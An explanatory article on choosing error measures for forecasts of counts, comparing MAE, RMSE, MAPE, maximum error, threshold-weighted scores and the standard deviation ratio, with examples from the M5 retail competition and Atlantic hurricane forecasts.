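A skilled forecast can have a higher MAE than a forecast of zero. Suppose the true mean is 0.2 in half of all years and 0.6 in the other half, and a forecaster always knows which kind of year is coming. Forecasting the correct mean gives an MAE of 0.49, while always forecasting zero gives 0.40. The skilled forecast has the lowest RMSE, at 0.63, compared with 0.66 for a constant forecast of 0.4 and 0.77 for zero. Someone using MAE alone would therefore choose zero over the only forecast that distinguishes between the two kinds of year.

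Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, advises people who have to report MAE to report the bias as well. Reporting the bias exposes this problem, because forecasting zero for a count with a mean of 0.5 has a bias of −0.5. Kolassa prefers forecasts that give a probability for every possible count, because two distributions can share a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0 but differ greatly in their extremes. In one of his examples, a count above three is about 34 times as likely under one distribution as under the other.

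RMSE gives weaker protection against forecasts of zero as events become rarer. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) cites an earlier study of an air force's demand data in which both MAE and RMSE ranked a forecast of zero above exponential smoothing. Exponential smoothing is a standard method that forecasts a weighted average of past demand, with the most weight on recent periods. A forecast of zero can rank well on RMSE because its expected squared error is only *μ*² more than the variance, where *μ* is the mean. When the mean and variance are both 0.05, the difference is 0.0025, so the RMSE is just 2.5% higher than for a forecast equal to the true mean. A method whose forecasts typically stray from the true mean by more than 0.05 will have a higher RMSE than a forecast of zero.

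The 2013 paper found similar problems in experiments on artificial data and recommends none of the existing accuracy measures for such demand. That seems too strong for squared error, because the true mean still has the lowest expected score, although it takes a long record to show this when the count is very rare.

### Many zeros in the M5 competition

Shops often have to forecast rare counts, because many products sell only occasionally. In the M5 competition of 2020, organised from the University of Nicosia, teams forecast daily sales at the American retailer Walmart for the next 28 days. The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores and made 42,840 series, including totals for departments, stores and states. Most of the series had sporadic sales, according to the university's *M5 competition* page.

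Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, explain why the organisers chose squared errors. They wanted forecasts of average sales, and absolute errors would have given better scores to methods that forecast close to zero. The previous competition, M4, had used a percentage error and a scaled version of MAE. For M5 the organisers used the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE). In this formula, *n* is the number of days in the earlier data and *h* is the 28 days to forecast:

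$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(f_t-y_t)^2}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}$$

The numerator is the MSE of the forecasts. The denominator is the MSE of persistence on the earlier data, where each day's forecast is the previous day's sales. Dividing removes the units, so the organisers could average scores across products that sell by the hundred and products that sell twice a week. A day with no sales doesn't make the score undefined, because the formula never divides by a single day's sales.

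The organisers started the sum in the denominator at each product's first sale. Otherwise, a long run of zeros before the product went on sale would have made persistence look almost perfect and every forecast look bad by comparison. They weighted each series by its recent dollar sales, so errors on important products counted more.

The submission format also discouraged zeros. Teams submitted forecasts only for individual products in individual stores, and the organisers added these up to get the forecasts for departments, stores and states. A team that entered zero for every slow seller would have had totals much too low.

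Of the 5,507 teams, 48% beat persistence, but only 7.5% beat the best of the organisers' standard methods, a version of exponential smoothing. The five winning teams all improved on that method by more than 20%.

### Percentage errors

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each absolute error by the outcome and averages the results:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|f_i-y_i|}{y_i}$$

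Businesses like absolute percentage errors because they have no units. In the three most recent surveys that Gneiting lists, between 44% and 52% of respondents used them, and no more than 10% used squared errors.

MAPE fails on counts that include zeros because it divides by the outcome. With a Poisson mean of 0.5, the outcome would be zero in 61% of periods. Some software skips those periods. As *Error measures* points out, a forecast of 100 and a forecast of 1,000 then both leave the score unchanged when nothing sells. The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides by the average of the forecast and the outcome instead. When the outcome is zero and the forecast isn't, sMAPE is 200%, whether the forecast was 1 or 1,000.

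MAPE is misleading even without zeros, because it gives errors in quiet periods far more weight. A forecaster can therefore improve the score by forecasting below the average. *Error measures* illustrates this with a fair die, whose average roll is 3.5. Forecasting 3.5 every time has an expected MAPE of 71%. Forecasting 3 lowers it to 61%, and forecasting 2 lowers it to 52%.

The hurricane record has the same problem. Colorado State's August forecasts have a MAPE of 47%, but this falls to 21% without 2026, when the forecast was four hurricanes and one formed, an error of 300%. The 2025 forecast was also three too high, but the percentage error was 60% because five hurricanes formed. The best constant forecast for the eleven years by MAPE would be 5, which scores 68% against 73% for 7. Yet a forecast of 5 is off by an average of 3.4 hurricanes, and a forecast of 7 by only 2.3.

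Held and Meyer note that influenza forecasters commonly use MAPE, but they call the feature for which it is consistent "rather exotic". *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) criticizes machine learning papers at leading conferences, some of them prizewinners, for using MAPE on plainly unsuitable data.

Dividing the total absolute error by the total of the outcomes avoids most of this. For Colorado State that gives 19 / 84, or 23%, and it works as long as at least one event occurs. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* proposes the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the MAE by the MAE of persistence on earlier data. Both measures divide MAE by a number that is the same for every forecaster, so they rank forecasters exactly as MAE does, and a forecast of zero still scores best when events are rare.

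### Rounding to a whole number

A forecast of 7.2 hurricanes can look odd, and many forecasters round. What this costs depends on the measure.

Rounding the mean to a whole number raises the expected MSE by the square of the rounding distance. That distance is at most 0.5, so the MSE rises by at most 0.25. For a Poisson count with a mean of 7.2, rounding down to 7 raises the MSE from 7.2 to 7.24, and the RMSE barely changes. For a mean of 0.5, rounding in either direction adds 0.25 to the MSE, and the RMSE rises from 0.71 to 0.87.

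Rounding a forecast to a whole number can lower its expected MAE. The expected absolute error changes linearly between neighbouring whole numbers, so one of the two is always at least as good as any fraction between them. The better one may not be the nearest. For a Poisson count with mean 0.6, the expected absolute error is 0.66 for a forecast of 0.6, 0.60 for a forecast of 0, and 0.70 for a forecast of 1, which is what ordinary rounding would give.

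A forecaster who wants a whole number for use with MAE should therefore report the median instead of rounding the mean. In *On the order-up-to policy with intermittent integer demand and logically consistent forecasts*, Rostami-Tabar and Disney forecast demand for slow-moving goods with both the mean and the median, because the choice also affects how much stock a shop orders.

Rounding has little effect on the errors for the hurricane record. Rounding the long-run average of 7.2 to a constant forecast of 7 lowers the MAE from 2.29 to 2.27 and raises the RMSE from 3.23 to 3.26. Rounding causes large errors when someone adds up many small forecasts. If 1,000 products each sell 0.4 units a day on average and the forecaster rounds every forecast to zero, the forecast for the whole shop is zero, but it sells about 400 units a day. Adding the forecasts before rounding avoids this.

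### The dispute over which measure to prefer

Earth scientists have argued about MAE and RMSE for two decades, and statisticians did so long before them. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, object that RMSE mixes the average size of the errors with how much their sizes vary and the square root of the number of errors. They regard MAE as the natural measure of average error. In one of their examples, several sets of four errors all have an MAE of 2, but the RMSE ranges from 2, when every error is 2, to 4, when three errors are 0 and one is 8.

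Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, reply that this proves only that the two measures are different, since one could just as easily find sets of errors with the same RMSE and different MAEs. That seems right. Whether four misses of 2 are as bad as a single miss of 8 depends on the consequences of the misses, not on how they are averaged.

The objection about the number of errors is even weaker, because RMSE does not keep growing as a record gets longer. Only its upper limit for a given MAE, which is MAE times the square root of the number of errors, keeps rising. When Chai and Draxler generated normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, RMSE settled at 1.00 and MAE at 0.80 in samples of up to a million errors.

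Willmott and colleagues had also claimed that measures based on squares violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. In their example, the direct route of 4 is shorter than the detour of 2 + 3, but after squaring, 16 is more than 4 + 9. Chai and Draxler point out that it is MSE that violates the rule, and they prove that RMSE, which takes the square root, satisfies it.

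Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017) restated their case in *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*, an article in Eos. They added that RMSE can rise while MAE falls, which they consider a reason not to compare models by RMSE. This happens with the constant forecasts for the hurricane record when the constant changes from 7.64 to 7. It is expected, because the mean is the constant forecast with the lowest RMSE and the median is the one with the lowest MAE, and it counts no more against RMSE than against MAE.

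Chai and Draxler have a positive argument too. When errors follow a normal distribution, they write, RMSE describes that distribution better than MAE does. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, agrees about normal errors but thinks both sides missed the underlying reason. The reason is likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data that actually occurred. If errors are independent and normal with a fixed standard deviation *σ*, the logarithm of the likelihood is

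$$\log L = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2$$

so the model with the smallest squared errors makes the data most likely. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than the normal and more extreme values. Its formula contains the sum of the absolute errors instead, so the model with the smallest MAE wins. Hodson concludes that neither measure is better in general, and that errors which fit neither distribution call for something else.

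Errors in forecasts of rare counts fit neither. Someone who forecasts 0.5 for a count can have errors of +0.5, −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and so on, and nothing in between. The errors can't be large on the positive side, because the count can't fall below zero. Hodson's principle still works if the likelihood comes from the Poisson distribution. For a constant forecast *λ* it is

$$\log L = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i\ln\lambda - \lambda - \ln y_i!\right)$$

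Setting the slope of the Poisson log-likelihood to zero gives (∑*y*<sub>*i*</sub>) / *λ* = *n*, so the most likely *λ* is the average of the outcomes, which is also the constant forecast with the lowest RMSE. This is a good reason to prefer RMSE to MAE for Poisson counts, and it doesn't require normal errors. However, other measures consistent for the mean take better account of the extra scatter in busy years.

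The best argument for MAE is that it is less sensitive to outliers than RMSE. In the example from *Error measures* where outcomes alternate between 10 and 12, the forecasts that move in step with the outcomes beat the constant forecast of 11 on both measures. If one of the ten monthly outcomes changes from 10 to 20, the moving forecasts still have the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8), but the constant forecast has the lower RMSE (3 against 3.4), because that one month outweighs the nine in which the moving forecasts were closer.

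If the 20 was a typing mistake, that is a serious defect in RMSE. Brassington recommends MAE for real-time work partly because faulty observations are likely there. But the extreme hurricane counts are real, including the 14 hurricanes of 2020, and a forecast that missed that count by seven would have failed when people most needed it. Chai and Draxler suggest that removing outliers might be justifiable if they are several orders of magnitude larger than the other errors, but nothing in the hurricane record comes close to that. The one known correction, from 13 hurricanes to 14 in 2020, raises Colorado State's MAE by 5.6% and its RMSE by only 3.7%, because the error it changes is small.

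Chai and Draxler favour reporting both MAE and RMSE. Hodson is wary of this because the two overlap and readers have no guidance on how much weight to give each. The choice between them often doesn't change how forecasts rank. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large comparison of forecasting methods, found only small discrepancies between the rankings that different measures produce, and in the hurricane record MAE and RMSE give the same order. With rare counts the order can reverse, so whoever runs the check needs to decide beforehand whether the forecasts are meant to be means or medians.

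The hurricane record is also short for estimating either MAE or RMSE. In a simulation by Chai and Draxler, five sets of ten errors drawn from the same distribution had RMSEs from 0.81 to 1.10 and MAEs from 0.65 to 0.89. For records of that size, they suggest that showing the individual errors is probably better than calculating any summary measure.

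## What the maximum error shows and what it hides

The maximum error of Colorado State's August forecasts for 2016 to 2026 is 3 hurricanes. It is 7 for the constant baseline and 8 for persistence. These are the three largest errors of each:

| | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| August forecast | −3 (2018) | +3 (2025) | +3 (2026) |
| Constant 7 | −7 (2020) | +6 (2026) | −4 (2024) |
| Persistence | −8 (2020) | +7 (2021) | +6 (2025) |

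Both baselines had their largest errors in 2020, when 14 hurricanes formed. Without that season, the constant baseline's maximum error would be 6. Colorado State missed by 3 hurricanes in three different years, so dropping any one of those years would leave its maximum error at 3.

The maximum error does not show how often large misses happen. Over eleven years, a forecaster who misses by three every year has a maximum error of 3, and so does one who misses by three once and is exactly right in the other ten years. Their MAEs are 3 and 0.27.

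The maximum error is also different from the error in the maximum, which is the difference between the highest forecast and the highest observed value. *HydroTest*, by Dawson, Abrahart and See, describes a set of tools for checking river forecasts, and the tools list both values. The two can match even when the forecasts are poor. The highest persistence forecast and the highest outcome were both 14, but the forecast of 14 came a year late.

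### Limits set by MAE and RMSE

For any record of *n* years,

$$\text{MAE} \le \text{RMSE} \le \text{Maximum error} \le \sqrt{n}\times\text{RMSE}$$

RMSE can't exceed the maximum error because an average of squares can't exceed the largest square. The maximum error can't exceed √*n* times the RMSE because the largest squared error is one of the terms in the sum of squared errors, which equals *n* times the MSE. For the August forecasts, the MAE is 1.73, the RMSE is 1.98, the maximum error is 3 and √*n* times the RMSE is 6.56.

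These limits can expose mistakes in published figures. For example, an RMSE of 1.98 and a maximum error of 7 can't both be right for the same eleven years. But the limits are too wide to replace the maximum error. Someone who knew only the RMSE and the number of years could tell only that Colorado State's largest miss was between 2 and 6 hurricanes.

### Longer records have larger maximums

Another year of forecasts can lower the MAE or the RMSE, but it can never lower the maximum error. Suppose the errors are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. The chance that all *n* of them lie within a distance *m* of zero is the chance for one year raised to the power *n*. The median of the maximum error is the *m* that makes this chance one half:

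$$P(|e| \le m)^n = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With ten years, each error must have a 93.3% chance of lying within *m*, so the median *m* is about 1.8*σ*. It rises to 2.4*σ* with 40 years and 2.7*σ* with 100. A forecaster with 100 years of forecasts will therefore typically have a maximum error about 50% larger than an equally good forecaster with ten. Comparing their maximum errors is fair only over the years that both forecast.

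Counts behave in much the same way. If a yearly count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4 and the forecast is always 4, the median of the maximum error is 4 after ten years, 5 after 40 and 6 after 100, while the RMSE stays at about 2. The maximum error keeps growing, but slowly. *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2009) proves that the expected maximum of *M* independent Poisson counts with the same mean grows no faster than log *M* / log log *M*, up to a constant factor.

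### Which forecasts it rewards

Unlike MAE and MSE, the maximum error is not an average over years, and it isn't a consistent measure for the median or the mean. Let *L* be the lowest outcome in a record and *H* the highest. A constant forecast *c* then has

$$\text{Maximum error} = \frac{H-L}{2} + \left|c - \frac{H+L}{2}\right|$$

so the best constant in hindsight is the midpoint between the two extremes. For the hurricane record that is 7.5, halfway between 1 and 14, with a maximum error of 6.5. The other nine seasons have no influence on it. They could all have had two hurricanes, or all 13, and the best constant would still be 7.5.

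A forecaster who has to choose *c* in advance should pick the median of that midpoint, because the second term is an absolute error. The best forecast therefore depends on the length of the record. For the same Poisson count with a mean of 4, it is 4 over ten years, 4.5 over 40 and 5 over 100, because the lowest count can't fall below zero while the highest keeps rising. Since a Poisson count has no upper limit, no forecast can guarantee that the maximum error will stay below any given number.

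Judging forecasters only on maximum error also weakens their incentive to be accurate. Once a forecaster has missed by eight, later misses of eight or less don't affect the score, so the forecaster has no reason to reduce them.

### Nine hurricanes forecast, one observed

The University of Arizona's *Forecast of the 2026 Hurricane Activities over the North Atlantic* (2026), issued in April, predicted nine hurricanes, with a 67% chance of between seven and eleven. One formed, so the error was +8, compared with an MAE of 2.2 when the method was validated.

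*June Update for the 2026 Hurricane Season* (Zeng and Davis, 2026) lowered the university's forecast to five hurricanes before the season's peak, mainly because the tropical Atlantic had warmed less than expected from March to May. The June forecast was four too high. It belongs with the university's other June forecasts, which had an average error of 2.0 hurricanes since 2014, and the error of +8 stays in the April record.

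One miss of this size has a limited effect on the average. The validation covers the 18 seasons from 2008 to 2025, and adding 2026 raises the MAE from 2.2 to about 2.5. The university's five-year-average baseline would have forecast 7.6 and missed by 6.6, raising its MAE from 2.8 to about 3.0. The method's skill over this baseline drops from 21% to about 17%. Much of the miss came from the season itself, since Colorado State's April forecast was also five too high.

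Bad luck is a poor explanation for the rest. If the true mean had been nine, a Poisson count would be one or zero only 0.12% of the time, compared with 4% for a mean of five. People single out this forecast because it missed, but even across 19 seasons, the chance of at least one outcome as unlikely as the 0.12% one is only about 2%. The model's estimate for 2026 was almost certainly too high.

The error could have come from the model's inputs or from how they were used. The inputs are forecasts of sea surface temperature in the tropical Atlantic and the part of the Pacific used to track El Niño. The Atlantic forecast was probably too warm, judging by the reason given for the June revision. The Pacific forecast was probably about right, because NOAA reports that its forecasters predicted the very strong El Niño months ahead.

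But that Pacific value was the highest in the model's data. The model is a random forest, a machine learning method that essentially averages the outcomes of past seasons with similar inputs. It can't project a trend beyond the strongest El Niño in its data, so it may have underestimated the effect of this one. The April document describes the forecast of an active year as "surprising" given the El Niño. By June, Zeng and Davis expected El Niño to reduce activity by about 30% and to outweigh the effect of the warm Atlantic.

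Rerunning the April model with the observed temperatures would help separate the two explanations. If the model still forecast eight or nine hurricanes, the inputs would not be the cause of the error. Until then, it seems reasonable to trust the method nearly as much as before in ordinary years and much less when an input is outside the range of past seasons.

The earlier averages did not reveal this weakness. Davis and Zeng (2025), in *Forecast of the 2025 Hurricane Activities over the North Atlantic*, reported the same validation MAE of 2.2, and their forecast of seven hurricanes for 2025 was only two too high. The university had also made few real forecasts. It introduced its April forecast in 2022, according to FOX Weather's *Atlantic hurricane season* (2026), so the 2026 forecast was only the fifth.

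### When the maximum error is useful

The maximum error helps catch large mistakes in the data. If someone typed Colorado State's 2018 forecast as 50 instead of 5, the maximum error would rise from 3 to 42 and identify the faulty entry. Pairing each forecast with the following year's outcome, an easy mistake in a spreadsheet, would raise it to 7. Small mistakes can go unnoticed, since Colorado State's maximum error is 3 whether the 2020 count is the original 13 hurricanes or the revised 14.

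The maximum error is a natural starting point for planning for a bad year, but future errors can exceed it. If the forecasts stay equally good and every order of the errors is equally likely, then after eleven years the next error is no more likely to be the largest than any of the previous eleven. The chance that it sets a new record is therefore at most 1 in 12. Over the next eleven years, the chance of a new record could be as high as one half. If a plan for a decade of hurricane seasons allows for a miss of up to three, there is a fair chance that a larger one will occur.

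A maximum error should come with its year, its sign and the next-largest errors. The year lets readers look for a cause, such as the El Niño of 2026. The sign matters because an underforecast can leave an emergency agency short of supplies, while an overforecast may leave it with supplies it doesn't need. The next-largest errors show whether the worst miss was isolated. Persistence missed by eight, seven and six hurricanes in three different years, so its maximum error of eight wasn't isolated.

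### Measures that emphasise busy seasons

Calculating the MAE or RMSE for the extreme years alone rewards exaggerated forecasts, as Taggart (2021) shows in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*. In Taggart's example, a weather agency compares two rainfall forecasting systems only on hours with at least 20 mm of rain. A system then scores best by forecasting the average rainfall for such hours whenever they are possible, however unlikely they are. Selecting cases by their forecasts instead is also flawed, because forecasters can influence which cases count.

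The hurricane record has the same weakness. Ten or more hurricanes formed in 2017, 2020 and 2024. Someone who forecast 11 every year, without knowing which seasons would be busy, would have an MAE of 1.33 in those three seasons, lower than Colorado State's 1.67.

Taggart's solution keeps every year in the record and splits each squared error at a threshold *a*. For a forecast *f* and an outcome *y*, the upper part is

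$$S_{\text{upper}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if both are below } a \\ (f-y)^2 & \text{if neither is below } a \\ (y-a)^2 & \text{if only } f \text{ is below } a \\ (f-y)^2-(a-y)^2 & \text{if only } y \text{ is below } a \end{cases}$$

and the lower part is the rest of the squared error. Each part is consistent for the mean, so a forecaster can't expect to improve either score by exaggerating. With a threshold of ten hurricanes, the totals for the eleven years are:

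| | MAE in the three busy seasons | Lower part, all years | Upper part, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| August forecast | 1.67 | 38 | 5 |
| Constant 7 | 4.67 | 100 | 17 |
| Persistence | 5.00 | 141 | 68 |
| Constant 11 | 1.33 | 157 | 80 |

The constant forecast of 11 drops from first place to last, because its false alarms in the other eight seasons now count. Colorado State has the lowest total in both parts. Three busy seasons are a very small sample, and in a real check the threshold would have to be set before anyone saw the outcomes.

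The upper part also reflects how much users lose by acting on an imperfect forecast. Suppose different users each act when the forecast exceeds their own threshold, and all the thresholds are above ten hurricanes. If the forecast and the outcome are both below ten, every user makes the right decision and the upper part is zero. Otherwise, Taggart shows that the upper part is proportional to the users' average loss compared with having a perfect forecast, for decisions such as whether to make an investment with a fixed cost.

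Splitting the error at a threshold can reveal differences that the overall average hides. In a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, Taggart compared a system whose errors grew with the outcome to one whose errors had the same spread throughout. Their MSEs were almost equal, at 4.14 and 4.02. The first system had much less error below the threshold (0.61 against 2.65) but much more above it (3.53 against 1.36).

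*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that expected scores can't reliably distinguish between forecasts by their tails, meaning how quickly probability falls as outcomes get larger. This holds even if forecasters report a full probability distribution. Taggart's measure avoids this problem by doing an easier task. It assesses how good forecasts of the mean are for people whose decisions depend on high counts.

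## Checking variability with the standard deviation ratio

Someone who forecast seven hurricanes every year from 2016 to 2026 would have an MAE of 2.27, compared with 1.73 for Colorado State's August forecasts. That is respectable for a constant forecast, but people could not have used it to tell which years would be busy. They would have expected an average season both in 2020, when 14 hurricanes formed, and in 2026, when one formed.

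A constant forecast is easy to identify from its SD ratio, which is always 0. Colorado State's August forecasts have a ratio of 0.75. Weather and climate researchers calculate the same ratio. NOAA's *Grid-to-Grid* charts compare the standard deviation of weather forecasts with that of the analysis, the best estimate of the actual weather. The documentation of climpred, a software library for checking climate forecasts, lists 1 as the "perfect" value.

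Perfect forecasts have a standard deviation ratio of 1, but forecasters who are sometimes wrong will usually make larger errors if they aim for that ratio.

### How the ratio affects squared error

The rule that splits the MSE into MAE² and a variance also works for errors with their signs, whose average is the bias:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{Var}(f-y)$$

The variance of a difference depends on the spread of both series and on how closely they move together:

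$$\text{Var}(f-y) = \text{SD}(f)^2 + \text{SD}(y)^2 - 2r\,\text{SD}(f)\,\text{SD}(y)$$

MET's *Appendix C Verification Measures*, part of the manual for a set of tools for checking weather forecasts, gives the MSE in this form. Now write *a* for the SD ratio, so that SD(*f*) is *a* times SD(*y*). Substituting gives

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{SD}(y)^2\,(1 + a^2 - 2ar)$$

Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, derived an equivalent formula for models of river flow. The expression in brackets can also take this form:

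$$1 + a^2 - 2ar = (a-r)^2 + (1-r^2)$$

The term 1 − *r*² doesn't depend on the ratio, and (*a* − *r*)² is zero when *a* equals *r* and positive otherwise. For forecasts with a given positive correlation, the MSE is therefore lowest when the SD ratio equals the correlation. A ratio of 1 is best only if the correlation is also 1. If the correlation is zero or negative, the best ratio is 0, which means a constant forecast.

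For example, suppose the ratio *a* is 1 and the correlation *r* is 0.5. The straight line that best predicts outcomes from forecasts has a slope of *r*/*a*, which is 0.5. When the forecast is four hurricanes above average, the outcome will typically be two above average, so the forecaster would have done better to forecast two above. Halving every forecast's distance from the average would also halve the standard deviation of the forecasts, which would lower the ratio to 0.5.

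Colorado State's August forecasts have a standard deviation ratio of 0.75, close to the best ratio, which equals their correlation with the outcomes, 0.79. This difference adds 0.02 to the MSE of 3.91, and bias adds 0.07. The rest comes from the imperfect correlation, which stretching or shrinking the forecasts could not have improved.

These figures use standard deviations that divide by the number of years. With MET's version, which divides by one less, the formula would give an MSE of 4.29 instead of 3.91.

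Dividing the MSE by the variance of the outcomes turns it into a skill score against a forecast that always equals the outcomes' average. US CLIVAR, an American climate research programme, writes this score as

$$\text{Skill} = r^2 - (r-a)^2 - \left(\frac{\text{bias}}{\text{SD}(y)}\right)^2$$

The August forecasts score 62%. If forecasts are unbiased, their skill is positive only if the standard deviation ratio is less than twice the correlation. Forecasts that vary too much can therefore be worse than a constant forecast, even when they tend to rise and fall in the right years.

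The difference *r* − *a* is called conditional bias, and climpred lists 0 as its perfect value. The library also has a target of 1 for the SD ratio. Conditional bias is 0 when the SD ratio equals the correlation, so a forecast can meet both targets only if its correlation is 1.

### Why forecasts of counts should vary less than the counts

Suppose again that half of all hurricane seasons have an expected count of 4 and the other half 10, with Poisson scatter around those means. The total variance is 16, of which 9 comes from the difference between the two kinds of season and 7 from the Poisson scatter.

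A forecaster who always knows the expected count will forecast either 4 or 10. Nobody could do better without foreseeing chance events. The standard deviation is 3 for the forecasts and 4 for the outcomes, so the SD ratio is 0.75. The correlation is also 0.75, and the RMSE is the square root of 7, or 2.65.

To get a ratio of 1, the forecaster has to stretch the forecasts to 3 and 11. Every forecast is then one hurricane further from the average than it should be, which adds 1 to the MSE. The RMSE rises to 2.83, and the MAE rises from 2.03 to 2.18. The correlation is still 0.75 because the forecaster has learned nothing new about the seasons.

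The same reasoning works for any outcome that is partly predictable. Let *M* be the expected count given everything the forecaster knows. The outcome is *M* plus a chance part that is unrelated to *M*, so the variances add:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(M) + \text{chance variance}$$

For a forecaster who reports *M*, the SD ratio and the correlation are both

$$a = r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(M)}{\text{Var}(Y)}}$$

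So the best ratio is the square root of the share of variance that the forecaster can predict. If the counts are Poisson around *M*, the chance variance equals the long-run average count. The table applies this to a forecaster who knows which of two equally common kinds of year is coming.

| Expected count in the two kinds of year | Predictable variance | Chance variance | Best SD ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
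| 0.2 or 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 6 or 8 | 1 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 4 or 10 | 9 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 40 or 100 | 900 | 70 | 0.96 |

Yearly counts of 40 and 100 differ by the same proportion as counts of 4 and 10, but chance accounts for less of the difference because the counts are larger. A standard deviation ratio near 1 is therefore a sensible goal when forecasting a supermarket's total sales, but a poor one for a product that sells twice a week.

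For rare counts, a ratio of 1 can sometimes be reached only with absurd forecasts. The forecaster in the first row would have to forecast −0.26 events in quiet years and 1.06 in busy ones. These forecasts would have an RMSE of 0.78, slightly worse than forecasting zero every year.

Nobody knows the predictable share for Atlantic hurricanes exactly. If it matched the 50–60% that Klotzbach and colleagues found for hurricane activity in general, the best ratio would be between 0.71 and 0.77, and Colorado State's 0.75 would fall within that range.

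The Poisson model suggests a lower best ratio of about 0.5, because the outcomes since 2016 have a mean of 7.6 and a variance of 10.2, which leaves only 2.6 for the predictable part. But the August forecasts had an MSE of 3.9, well below the 7.6 expected from chance alone under the model. Hurricanes that formed before the August forecast may explain some of this, since the forecasters already knew about them. The forecasters may also have been lucky, since even forecasts equal to the true Poisson means would have an MSE that low in roughly one eleven-year record in ten.

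Extreme seasons also have a large effect on the ratio in a short record. Leaving out 2020 and 2026 raises Colorado State's ratio from 0.75 to 1.05, because the outcomes vary much less without them. The correlation in the other nine years is only 0.50, so the forecasts for those years varied about twice as much as they should have. Their MSE was 3.33, higher than the 3.11 for a constant forecast equal to the average of those nine outcomes.

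### Why good forecasts look timid in extreme years

A forecaster with the best ratio will seem too cautious to anyone who looks only at the extreme outcomes. In the example with expected counts of 4 and 10, no forecast is above 10, but more than ten hurricanes form in 21% of seasons, so the forecasts for those seasons are all too low. On average, the forecast is only 0.56 higher for each extra hurricane that forms, because the slope of the line that predicts forecasts from outcomes is *a* times *r*.

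Colorado State's record partly fits this pattern. The forecasts were too high by three in both seasons with five hurricanes or fewer, and too low by two in two of the three seasons with ten or more. These errors alone don't show that the forecasters should have predicted more extreme counts.

When Colorado State forecast a busy or a quiet season, however, the outcome was on average about as extreme as the forecast, so there was little reason to make the forecasts more extreme. The two seasons with forecasts of 12 had 14 and 11 hurricanes, an average of 12.5. The four seasons with forecasts of 8 averaged 7.5. The three lowest forecasts averaged 5, and those seasons averaged 5.3.

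Gupta and colleagues think both ways of grouping are legitimate. Someone who has just received a forecast needs to know what usually follows such a forecast, while someone responsible for flood warnings may care more about whether the model would have predicted a flood that did occur. Forecasts with the lowest squared error tend to underestimate floods, which is a real drawback, but a best estimate that is more extreme than the evidence supports will also cause more false alarms.

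### What a ratio of 1 costs

Unbiased forecasts with the best standard deviation ratio have a skill of *r*² relative to always forecasting the average outcome. Forcing the ratio to 1 lowers this skill to 2*r* − 1.

| Correlation | Skill with the best ratio | Skill with a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | −40% |

Matching the outcomes' variability adds very little to the root mean squared error of excellent forecasts but a lot to that of weak ones. If the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is below 0.5, forecasts with a standard deviation ratio of 1 have a larger root mean squared error than forecasting the outcomes' average every time.

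Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, prove this for formulas that researchers fit by maximizing the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE). This score is common in hydrology. It combines the ratio of the means, the SD ratio and the correlation, and its highest value is 1:

$$\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{\left(1-\frac{\text{mean}(f)}{\text{mean}(y)}\right)^2 + (1-a)^2 + (1-r)^2}$$

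In their simulation, a predictor had a correlation of 0.29 with the outcome, whose variance was 4.36. Fitting the formula by least squares gave predictions with a variance of 0.36. Maximizing KGE multiplied the predictions' distances from the average by about 3.5, so that their variance matched the outcome's. Their formulas imply that this raises the MSE from 4.0 to 6.2, which is worse than the 4.4 from always predicting the average.

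When the predictor is useless, least squares gives a constant forecast, which is the right response to having no information. KGE is undefined for constant forecasts, and maximizing it gives forecasts that vary as much as the outcomes. Tyralis and Papacharalampous point out that two opposite formulas then tie for the best score, one forecasting a high count when the predictor is high and the other forecasting a low count.

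For the hurricane record, stretching the August forecasts around their average until the ratio reaches 1 increases the errors modestly. It moves the forecast for 2020 from 12 to 13.4 and the forecast for 2026 from 4 to 2.7, both closer to the outcomes. But it also moves the forecast for 2018 from 5 to 4.0, when eight hurricanes formed, and the forecast for 2024 from 12 to 13.4, when 11 formed. KGE improves from 0.67 to 0.79, while the RMSE rises from 1.98 to 2.08 and the maximum error from 3 to 4.0.

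Gupta and colleagues, who introduced KGE, found a similarly small trade-off for river flow. They fitted a model of rainfall and runoff to 49 Austrian river basins, once by minimizing squared error and once by maximizing KGE. Minimizing squared error gave an SD ratio close to the correlation, and the ratio was within 10% of 1 in only 18% of the basins. Maximizing KGE brought it within 10% of 1 in every basin, with almost identical correlations.

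In three of the basins, the fit by KGE had a better correlation, a better SD ratio and less bias, but a worse squared error. For the Pitten River, the correlation rose from 0.863 to 0.866 and the SD ratio from 0.90 to 1.00, yet the skill fell from 0.742 to 0.730. Given the formula, this is not a paradox, although Gupta and colleagues treat it as one and count it against squared error. A ratio of 1 is an improvement only for someone who values realistic variability for its own sake.

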